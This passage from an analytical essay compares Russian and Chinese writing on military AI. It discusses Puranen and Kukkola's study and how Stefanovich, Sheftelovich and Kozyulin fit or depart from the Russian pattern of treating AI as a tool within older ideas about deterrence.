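- AI offers a cheap, asymmetric answer to stronger rivals.
- Information superiority decides wars.
- AI changes the quality of military power.
- AI affects nuclear deterrence and strategic stability.
- A great power needs its own AI to remain sovereign.

They found six in China and concluded that the two countries' views of future war are close but not identical. Chinese writers expect AI to transform armies and their organisation, with people and machines thinking together. Russian writers more often treat it as a new tool within older ideas about weapons, deterrence and information, and see it more as a threat than an opportunity.

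The contrast is probably real, but the categories make it look neater than it is. Some of the Russian authors in the sample predict that AI will make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, which is a large claim to make about a tool. Puranen and Kukkola also warn that debates in Russian journals do not fully match what the armed forces prepare for. Russian writers in the sample thought autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop, but if Bondar is right, the V2U arrived sooner.

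Stefanovich fits the Russian pattern best. He treats AI as support for commanders and an improvement to missiles, and judges it by its effect on deterrence. Sheftelovich is more sceptical than that pattern suggests, and warns in the working paper against treating AI as a "silver bullet". Kozyulin fits the pattern on strategic stability but not on military organisation. Puranen and Kukkola say that Russian scholars rarely discuss how AI will change the structure of armies, but Kozyulin predicted in 2018 that the traditional branches would change shape and combine in new ways around AI. On that question he is closer to the Chinese writers.
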